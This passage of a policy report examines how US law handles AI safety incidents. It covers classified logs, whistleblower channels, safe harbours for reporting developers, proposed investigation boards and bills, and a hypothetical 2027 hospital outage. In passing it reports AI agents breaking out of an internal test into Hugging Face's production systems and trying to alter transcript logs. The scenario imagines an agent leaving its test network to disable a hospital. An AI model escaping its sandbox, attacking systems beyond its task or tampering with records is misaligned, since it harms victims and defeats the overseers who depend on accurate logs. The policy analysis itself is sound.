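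A 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine exposed a weakness in this procedure. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The administration gave it to Congress under heavy public pressure, about six weeks after the whistleblower filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

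Federal law forbids agencies from punishing people who use these channels. But intelligence employees generally can't take a retaliation claim to court and must rely on inspectors general.

At AI companies, California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't cover contractors or most other staff, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities.

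US federal law protects private employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but it has no comparable protection designed for AI safety. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would add one. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it leaves national secrecy laws in place.

None of this would allow an engineer with a security clearance to give the Albany logs to California's attorney general or New York's AI office. State law can't authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets, and she could face prosecution. If her company was working for the NSA, she could safely take the logs to the agency's inspector general. An uncleared colleague who had learned of the break-in from ordinary company records could speak to state officials, but SB 53 would protect that colleague only if their job and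 the danger met the law's criteria.

### Declassification panels

Anyone can ask a US agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses on appeal, or takes too long, the requester can take the request to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Council staff. They can read the document and vote to declassify all or part of it, though the head of the agency can appeal to the president.

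Between 1996 and 2010, ISCAP released more information from 65% of the documents it reviewed, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011). It is hard to compare this with the courts' apparently much worse record, because ISCAP often deals with old historical documents and a release may consist of only a few extra lines. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, so few other people seem to benefit.

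According to the Information Security Oversight Office, ISCAP also hears appeals from people who lawfully hold classified information and think it shouldn't be secret. If the NSA gave one of the AI office's investigators access to the logs, she could challenge their classification, but she would have to keep them secret while she waited for a decision. The NSA could refuse to review the logs for an outside requester while a lawsuit over them was pending, so the office would probably have to choose between ISCAP and a FOIA suit.

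In 1992, Congress gave stronger powers to a more independent body, a review board of five people from outside government, when it passed a law on records of President Kennedy's assassination. The law presumed that every record should be released immediately. An agency that wanted to delay release needed clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm that outweighed the public interest. The board decided whether to allow the delay, and for executive branch records only the president could overrule it.

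The Assassination Records Review Board worked from 1994 to 1998 and voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had previously redacted. Agencies had to justify each deletion, which reversed the usual burden. But Congress had waited 29 years after President Kennedy's assassination to create the board, and presidents repeatedly delayed the full release of the records beyond the original deadline of October 2017. A similar board for AI incidents could start sooner, but recent logs are more likely to describe weaknesses that someone could still exploit.

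### What could New York get?

The times in the table are rough estimates for the Albany case, except where a law sets a deadline. The British row covers a hypothetical case in which GCHQ caused the same damage in Britain.

| Route | Who could see the logs | Likely time | What the public might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit in a US court | Perhaps the judge | Years | The government's reasons for secrecy, in general terms |
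| FOIA suit | The judge; the AI office, if it wins | One to several years | A list of records and perhaps redacted pages |
| Federal prosecution | The judge and cleared defence lawyers | One to three years | Evidence used at trial, or that prosecutors dropped the charges |
| British closed procedure | The judge and a special advocate | Months to nearly a decade | An open judgment with the secret parts removed |
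| Intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff | Days to months | Nothing, unless they publish a summary |
| Inspector general | Investigators inside the NSA | Weeks for access, months for findings | Perhaps an unclassified summary |
| ISCAP | Panel members and their staff; the AI office, if it wins | Several years | Perhaps a partly redacted log |
| Special review board | Board members and staff | Years, including time to pass a law | Potentially most of the logs |

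The people who could read the logs soonest don't work for New York. The AI office would probably do best to copy the Dutch investigators of Flight MH17 by asking the inspector general and New York's representatives in Congress one narrow question, whether anyone at the NSA knew that the agent had left its network before the hospital's systems failed. The NSA could probably declassify a yes or no without revealing what it was testing.

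## Should developers who report be protected from lawsuits and penalties?

A developer may want to keep an incident quiet even when nothing about it is classified. Hoefer points out that in a candid report, the developer explains what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details could help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault.

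A safe harbour is a legal promise that, within limits, an incident report will not be used against the company that filed it. Some safe harbours only keep the report out of court. Others stop regulators from acting on the facts in it, or excuse the company from liability for the harm itself. A broader safe harbour gives companies more reason to report, but it restricts victims and regulators more.

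### How aviation separates learning from blame

US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, so the Board doesn't have to offer immunity to hear about crashes. Federal law instead protects the Board's conclusions, by barring anyone from using any part of its accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The Board's rules apply this ban to its findings, including its view of the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. Victims' lawyers can use the measurements and maintenance history in those reports, but must prove fault with their own experts.

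When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air accident, the airline and the manufacturer usually help because they know the aircraft best. The Board doesn't let them send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. By contrast, CrowdStrike investigated the Hugging Face break-in as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

Aviation has a separate system for near-misses, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend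 their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes lessons from the reports. The FAA may not use the reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

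Other industries also tend to separate learning from punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that one system rarely serves both purposes, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. It suggests that AI might need several systems, each with a single purpose.

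Several reporting systems can also gather more evidence than one. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife were reported to the FAA's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. An AI incident reporting system could likewise take separate reports from engineers, outside testers and victims.

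The comparison has limits. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so NASA can hide who made a particular one. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and removing OpenAI's name from a report on Hugging Face would not have disguised it for long. Wei and Heim also compared how the systems work without measuring how many accidents each prevents. Even so, the AI governance think tank GovAI favours a similar approach. According to Hoefer, it recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

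### What US cyber law protects

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, courts must dismiss lawsuits over a company monitoring its own systems or sharing threat indicators (technical signs of an attack) if the company followed the Act's rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that this covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping law.

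The Act provides an antitrust exemption, protects legal privilege and limits enforcement. It also exempts information that companies share with the government from federal and state public-records laws. Regulators may still use the information to help write cybersecurity rules.

These protections cover the sharing of information, not the company's conduct in the incident. If an AI agent stole customers' data from a software company, the customers could still sue that company for poor security, even if it had promptly shared details of the attack. The agent's developer couldn't escape a lawsuit by sending the government a list of the flaws the agent had exploited.

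Companies also have some reason to doubt that the protection will be in force when they need it, because Congress has let the Act lapse twice and has not agreed on a long-term renewal.

The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, CIRCIA, comes closer to what an AI developer would want, although its reporting duties have not yet taken effect. A CIRCIA report, and any document that a company creates solely to prepare it, can't be demanded in a lawsuit or used as evidence in court. Regulators can't base enforcement on information obtained only through the report. The law doesn't protect server logs, staff messages and other records that exist for another reason. If a company fails to report and CISA subpoenas it, CISA can pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators.

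### What lawyers can keep confidential

Companies already have some protection through their lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what a company's employees told its lawyers during an internal investigation, but said the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A separate rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, though a judge can still order the company to hand over factual material in them if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get it elsewhere.

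If OpenAI's lawyers asked an engineer why the hacking test continued after the alert on 27 June, their notes of the interview would probably be privileged. But a plaintiff could still question the engineer under oath about what happened, and demand the messages staff exchanged that day.

Reports by outside security firms are harder to classify. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had at first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In an earlier case, the retailer Target kept much of its investigation confidential by running two inquiries, one for its lawyers and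 one for ordinary business purposes.

These rulings give a company a reason to circulate its findings less widely. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which drew on interviews with people in the breach-response industry, found that lawyers often discourage security firms from writing up their findings and recommendations. Sharing a privileged report with a regulator usually makes it available to plaintiffs too, unless a law provides otherwise. An AI developer that shared such a report to help the government could therefore weaken its own defence in a lawsuit.

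### The November change of direction

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Its leaders also talked about enforcement. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. Vice chair Scott Kupor cited existing product-liability law in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He planned to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But legal experts warned in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written for AI models.

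The Force took a softer line at a White House meeting on 12 November, which Semafor first reported. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a later Bloomberg report, in which an unnamed official said the Force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The Force reasoned that agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

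Accounts differ on who would benefit from the change. Bloomberg described it as an incentive for AI companies to report. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, also understood it as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. But Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said the Force had discussed protecting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, and had treated reporting standards for AI developers separately.

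The task force's wording favours the Reuters version. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller quotes its concern for organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That description fits a hospital whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI agent much better than it fits the agent's developer. The hospital also has a stronger case for leniency because it did not choose to run the agent.

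The advice offers limited protection, whoever it covers. Agencies can decide not to bring cases, but they can't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Federal agencies usually have five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could penalise a company for something it admitted during the 12 months. The White House met six AI companies on 3 December and announced deadlines for auditors and internal controls, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* doesn't mention liability.

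### What developers, enforcers and victims want

Developers argue through the Frontier Model Forum that broad reporting duties make companies less candid. OpenAI could add that California is using the company's own disclosures against it in a lawsuit.

AI companies often disclosed the 2026 incidents weeks or months late, CNA reported, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The delays give state enforcers reason to doubt that a safe harbour would have brought the evidence out sooner. But the companies had no safe harbour at the time, so the delays don't show whether they would have reported sooner with one.

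California and the FTC have both used subpoenas to get evidence from OpenAI. A safe harbour that protected the underlying facts as well as the report could make that evidence unusable in court. Neither party's state officials seem keen to give up such powers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican attorneys general demanded in August that OpenAI preserve its records, and that Democrats won five more attorney general offices in November. They also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to adopt both mandatory incident reporting and AI liability rules.

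Victims want different things from an incident report. Hugging Face mainly wanted the agents' traces. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting a false murder tip. Others may want compensation for repairing their systems. A confidential report to the federal government would help none of them unless the developer also had to tell the victims.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI developers from many lawsuits over their products' errors if they published details of how their models worked. The protection would not cover recklessness or misconduct, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The bill would go much further than protecting what a developer reports, because a victim could lose the right to sue over the harm itself.

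A bipartisan House bill from November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reported that nobody could face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. This goes further than the similar aviation rule, which bars the use of the transportation board's reports only in damages suits.

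### Testing a narrower rule

A company has no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so Congress could require incident reports without offering anything in return. But a company can satisfy a reporting duty with a few vague sentences. The best reason for a safe harbour is that it might persuade companies to explain what went wrong in useful detail.

A narrower rule could work like this:

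- The developer must report to the authorities and notify any victims within 15 days of discovering the incident.
- Nobody may use the report, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a damages suit or as the basis for a penalty.
- Courts and regulators can still obtain transcripts, logs, staff messages and other original records, even if the developer attached copies to its report.
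- A developer loses the protection if it conceals the incident, reports late or was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary mistake.

The table applies the 15-day limit to three incidents from 2026, treating the developer's first notice to a victim or the public as if it were the report.

| Incident | Developer's discovery | First notice | Within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
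| Hugging Face | 5 July (server takeover found) or 20 July (link to Hugging Face established) | 21 July | No, if the period began on 5 July; yes, if it began on 20 July |
| Medicare | By 12 August | 10 September | No |
| False murder tip in Philadelphia | Late September | Early October | Probably |

OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case. In the Hugging Face case, lawyers would argue about when OpenAI discovered the incident, but California could get the logs and the staff messages from June whatever the answer. Anthropic would probably keep its protection in the Philadelphia case, although the false tip went unnoticed for about two months. A time limit that ran from when a developer *should* have noticed an incident would penalise weak monitoring, but it could also deter companies from searching old transcripts and reporting what they find.

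The exclusion for gross negligence is the weakest part of the rule. A developer knows whether it is reporting on time and whether it is hiding anything, but it can't know whether a judge will later call its conduct grossly negligent. If it continued a test after an alert, one judge might see a reasonable mistake and another gross negligence. A cautious lawyer would therefore assume the report was unprotected and keep it vague.

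It would be better to keep the report out of evidence even if the developer was grossly negligent, and let the original records prove the negligence. Gross negligence could instead rule out any reduction in the penalty. The Justice Department already makes a similar distinction for companies that report their own crimes. Under a Criminal Division policy, a company that does so promptly, cooperates and fixes the problem can avoid prosecution, but it may lose that chance if there are serious aggravating circumstances, and it must give up its profits from the crime. According to National Law Review, the department's new AI task force plans to write guidance on prosecutions, which could explain how it will treat developers that report.

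Developers would still worry that opponents could use a report to find evidence against them. If the report mentions a message from 27 June, a plaintiff who has seen it can ask for that message. Banning all evidence derived from the report would prevent this but could also block legitimate cases. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because witnesses at his trial might have been influenced by testimony he had given Congress under immunity. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that nothing in its case came from a developer's report.

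Keeping reports out of lawsuits is easier to justify for near-misses, because no victim needs the evidence. Developers could report near-misses to a body that removes their names where possible, as NASA does for pilots, and that can't pass the reports to enforcers. The Super Intelligence Force is poorly suited to this because one of its leaders also chairs the FTC, an enforcement agency. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, can't punish developers and already receives voluntary incident reports, but it would need a legal guarantee that other agencies couldn't demand those reports.

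## Which legal duties have been proposed, and would they work?

A safe harbour may encourage a developer to report, but it doesn't give investigators a right to the evidence. Research groups and members of both parties in Congress have proposed laws or rules that would create that right. The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. As of early December 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law.

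### Apollo Research and METR

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published one of the more detailed schemes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would therefore have to report finding the model coaching a user through an attack on an electricity substation.

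The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, then demand documents and access to the model to find the cause. It could also order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega models this power on regulation in industries such as nuclear energy. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US regulator studied fire safety and in 1980 issued new rules for all plants.

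Ortega's definition covers near-misses without having to list them in advance. It also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a developer that claims less has less to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. A bigger limitation is that the scheme covers only models released to the public. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so the scheme probably wouldn't cover it, although Ortega says developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

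METR focuses more on what happens after an incident. It wants companies to log cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 such cases in a May 2026 report, with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The independent researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

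OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood interview staff but not run the main model. Repeated runs can show how often an agent behaves a certain way and what triggers the behavior, while a transcript only records what it did once. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts for the public.

So far METR is asking companies to agree to this, and a company that agrees can still set the scope. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said in a New York Times article that the OpenAI investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said in the same article that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

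### Auditors, investigation boards and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors the companies hire. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

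On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against. The four layers don't include a report to the government or the public, so an auditor who found that staff had dismissed a serious warning might tell only the company's directors.

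Two bills would create a permanent investigation board. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a board with five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. It could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that it would also examine near-misses and failures of regulatory oversight, and accept anonymised near-miss reports from organisations and individuals.

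The House's ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to review major cyber incidents. Members would choose cases by majority vote under published criteria, ExecutiveGov reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill includes rules on access to information and on protecting sensitive material. Press accounts don't mention a subpoena power.

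A board inside CISA might have to investigate CISA, which receives incident reports and advises likely victims on their defences. It would also belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in 2025. DHS had earlier asked Congress to give that board a basis in law. Its proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have required the secretary to share the board's reports with affected parties and the public, but allowed sharing only portions of them. Congress didn't pass it.

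Congress can also investigate without creating a new body. In the Brennan Center brief *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. That is a larger task than explaining one failed test because it requires records from several companies and from the agencies that were supposed to oversee them.

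Such an inquiry became more likely in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. They will control committee subpoenas from January, and Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the Democrats' agenda. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety also plans to assess the causes of AI failures, partly through its members' contacts in the intelligence community. The caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would learn only what those contacts chose to share.

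### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

The broadest bill is the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill would count loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report by 8 July, three days before its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

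Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told The New York Times that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented. He said he couldn't be sure because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports. Inside the Commerce Department, only staff with a "specific need to know" could read them. Congress and the president would get an anonymised annual summary, starting by January 2028, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

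The bill would require more openness about audits. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it unredacted records. Developers could redact the published version of its report to protect, for example, trade secrets or national security, but they would have to explain what kind of material they had removed and why. A participating state attorney general who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days.

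These reporting duties apply to developers, not to the agencies that use their models. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to report frontier AI incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package including the bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't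 passed by then has to be reintroduced.

Mark Warner's US Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, focuses on access to models before release. Developers would have to give the NSA a powerful model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Incident reports would go to NIST and remain voluntary. A new AI Risk Board, with members from agencies, companies and elsewhere, would identify dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would sponsor its members for Top Secret clearances, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to ensure that they could see relevant threat information. But each agency could still deny a member "any specific pieces of classified information", even if the member had the necessary clearances.

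Other bills overlap with these:

- The American AI Security Act, from November, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down dangerous models, and would require developers to report serious safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026).
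- The US House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce.

In September three senators, including the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The White House was also considering an industry-backed watchdog modelled on the body that polices US stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

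| Proposal | Who gets the evidence | Who may withhold it | What must be published | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A government agency | The agency can overrule the developer | Its three phases include no duty to publish | Research proposal |
| METR | Independent researchers | The company, unless a law or contract says otherwise | Nothing binding | Request to companies |
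| White House Accord | The auditor and a committee of directors | The company | Nothing | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Markey's board | The board, by subpoena | Anyone who successfully contests a subpoena | Findings and recommendations | Introduced |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | Depends on the bill's access rules | Criteria for choosing cases | Introduced 18 November |
| Congressional inquiry | Committees | Agencies and companies can resist or delay | Whatever the committee releases | New majorities from January |
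| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, licensed verifiers and participating state attorneys general | Developers can redact public versions | Redacted audit reports | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
| Warner's bill | NSA for models, NIST for voluntary reports | Any agency, for specific secrets | An incident database | Introduced 21 July |

### Preserving and sharing the evidence

These proposals mostly cover what developers tell the government, and do much less about evidence that the government or its contractors hold. A fuller law could impose seven duties on everyone involved: preserve evidence, notify one point of contact, pass the report to every competent regulator, admit investigators with security clearances, give signed reasons for each refusal, publish an unclassified summary by a deadline, and have an independent body review any continued secrecy.

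Preserving evidence has to come first. After a crash, US aircraft operators must protect the wreckage, recordings and relevant records until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. An AI operator would need to keep transcripts, network logs, the test environment and the model. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter to OpenAI that investigators had found the company's agents had tried to alter transcript logs. Copies should therefore be stored where the agents can't reach them.

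Preserving evidence costs money and creates risks. A developer can't freeze hundreds of millions of transcripts whenever a test goes wrong, a stored copy of a dangerous model could attract thieves, and a hospital can't keep its servers offline for months as evidence. A workable rule would cover only the agents and systems involved, and let victims rebuild their systems once someone had made a forensic copy. It should also require the developer to keep the model in a form that investigators can run, unlike the research model that OpenAI encrypted.

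A single point of contact would address the problem Australia had with OpenAI's email, which sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. Ortega notes that US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to tell their regulator about an incident, depending on severity, and can phone at any time. But whoever receives a report could bury it. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, has an interest in American AI companies' success. An inbox full of new vulnerabilities would also be a very attractive target for hackers.

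Both risks shrink if the contact has little discretion and the first notice contains little detail. The notice could give the time, the type of system, the known victims and whether the danger continues. The contact would issue a dated receipt and forward the notice. Technical details would follow through a secure channel.

Specifying which events companies must report is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the term "critical safety incident" could have the same problem as CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber reporting law, which after four years still had no settled definition of what to report. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control" either. It would help to list examples, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline.

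Passing the report to other regulators has a precedent in CIRCIA, which requires federal agencies that receive a cyber incident report to send it to CISA within 24 hours. But each extra recipient could leak the report. Some recipients can also sue developers, who may write less as a result. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had already objected to the data-sharing rules in the June draft of the House package.

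The Constitution also generally bars Congress from ordering state officials to run a federal programme, and the Supreme Court has left open whether Congress can require them to supply information. It would be safer to put the duty on the federal contact and let states join if they accept its security rules, much as the FRONTIER Act does for attorneys general. Each regulator would learn from the short notice that an incident had happened and whom to ask about it, which state officials often don't know now. The regulator could then use its own powers to ask for more.

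### Getting access to secret evidence

Investigators with clearances on the 9/11 Commission and the Dutch oversight committee have read secret files before. The most serious objection to legally requiring agencies to give investigators this access is constitutional. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. A president could therefore argue that Congress can't force the NSA to open a particular file. Warner's bill avoids that dispute by letting agencies refuse.

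Congress has more power to act than this suggests. *Egan* allowed for cases where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has passed laws on nuclear secrets and on classified evidence in criminal trials. A narrow right of access would be easier to defend in court, such as one that let a few named investigators read the logs of one incident but not everything about the programme behind it. The team would need to be formed before an incident, since clearances can take months. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, says outside testing organisations lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

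An agency that refuses access should have to give written reasons signed by a senior official. The courts already expect something similar when the government invokes the state secrets privilege, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to justify their redactions. This duty may not achieve much, because Perlin's study of public-records cases found that agencies usually won even when their explanations were poor, and a precise explanation can reveal the secret.

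The official could write two versions, a full one for the reviewers and a short public one giving the legal category and a date for reconsidering the decision. Signed reasons rarely get a file released by themselves, and their main benefit is that someone can check them later. The families in the B-29 case could compare the Air Force secretary's formal claim with the accident report only because he had signed a specific statement. At an intelligence agency, the director should sign, since the names of junior staff may be secret.

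### Publishing a summary and reviewing the secrecy

Under international aviation rules, investigators should publish their final report within 12 months if they can, and otherwise a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. Rules for AI incidents could also set deadlines, and 90 days seems reasonable for a first summary.

An early summary may be wrong, and it can unfairly blame people who have had no chance to respond. Britain's edited account of the Windscale fire came out quickly and was mostly accurate, but some staff resented it for decades. Officials could also meet the deadline by publishing a summary that contains no useful information.

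A law can list what the summary must contain: what the system did, whom it harmed, whether the danger is over, who knew and when, and what kind of material officials have withheld. It can also require dated corrections, since it can't prevent every error. The 90 days should run from the incident. The weakness in the House's proposed deadline for the Minab report is that it runs from the end of the investigation.

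The rest of the file needs a reviewer who doesn't work for the agency that wants it kept secret. The Assassination Records Review Board did this job for records about President Kennedy's death, but those records were old and safer to release than recent AI logs. Reviewers without technical knowledge would have to rely on the agency to tell them which lines matter, and might adopt its view over time. The president could also appoint sympathetic reviewers or try to dismiss difficult ones.

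The best protections against this are to give the reviewers fixed terms and their own technical staff. The law could make logs public by default once engineers have repaired the flaws they describe. The president would probably have to keep the final decision, but the law could limit that power as the Kennedy law did, by requiring the president to make the decision personally and certify it in writing. The FRONTIER Act's review of redactions is much weaker, because it would be conducted by an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department and covers developers' audit reports, not the government's own secrets.

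### A hospital outage in March 2027

Suppose a contractor is testing an AI agent for the NSA. The agent uses a commercial developer's model and is meant to attack only a copy of a foreign network. On Monday 1 March 2027 it finds a maintenance connection to the internet, reaches the network of a hospital in Sacramento, California, and disables the computers that run scheduling, scans and drug dispensing. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and the delay leaves one patient with a permanent injury. The contractor has the agent's logs on a classified system, and the developer has no copy.

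Under US law as it stood in early December 2026, events might go like this.

**Day 1, 1 March.** The hospital tells California's health department, as it must when an event threatens patients, and calls the FBI. The hospital doesn't know what attacked it. The contractor notices that the agent has left the test network and tells the NSA. The October guidance recommends telling the victim as well, but nobody has to follow it.

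**On day 3, 3 March,** the contractor reports to the Pentagon. A common clause in defence contracts requires it to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause mainly concerns harm to the contractor's own systems and data, so the contractor could argue that the clause doesn't apply when its agent damages someone else's. The hospital's consultants trace the attack to a rented server and can't tell who was using it. If CIRCIA's final rule is in force by then, the hospital has until 4 March to report to CISA.

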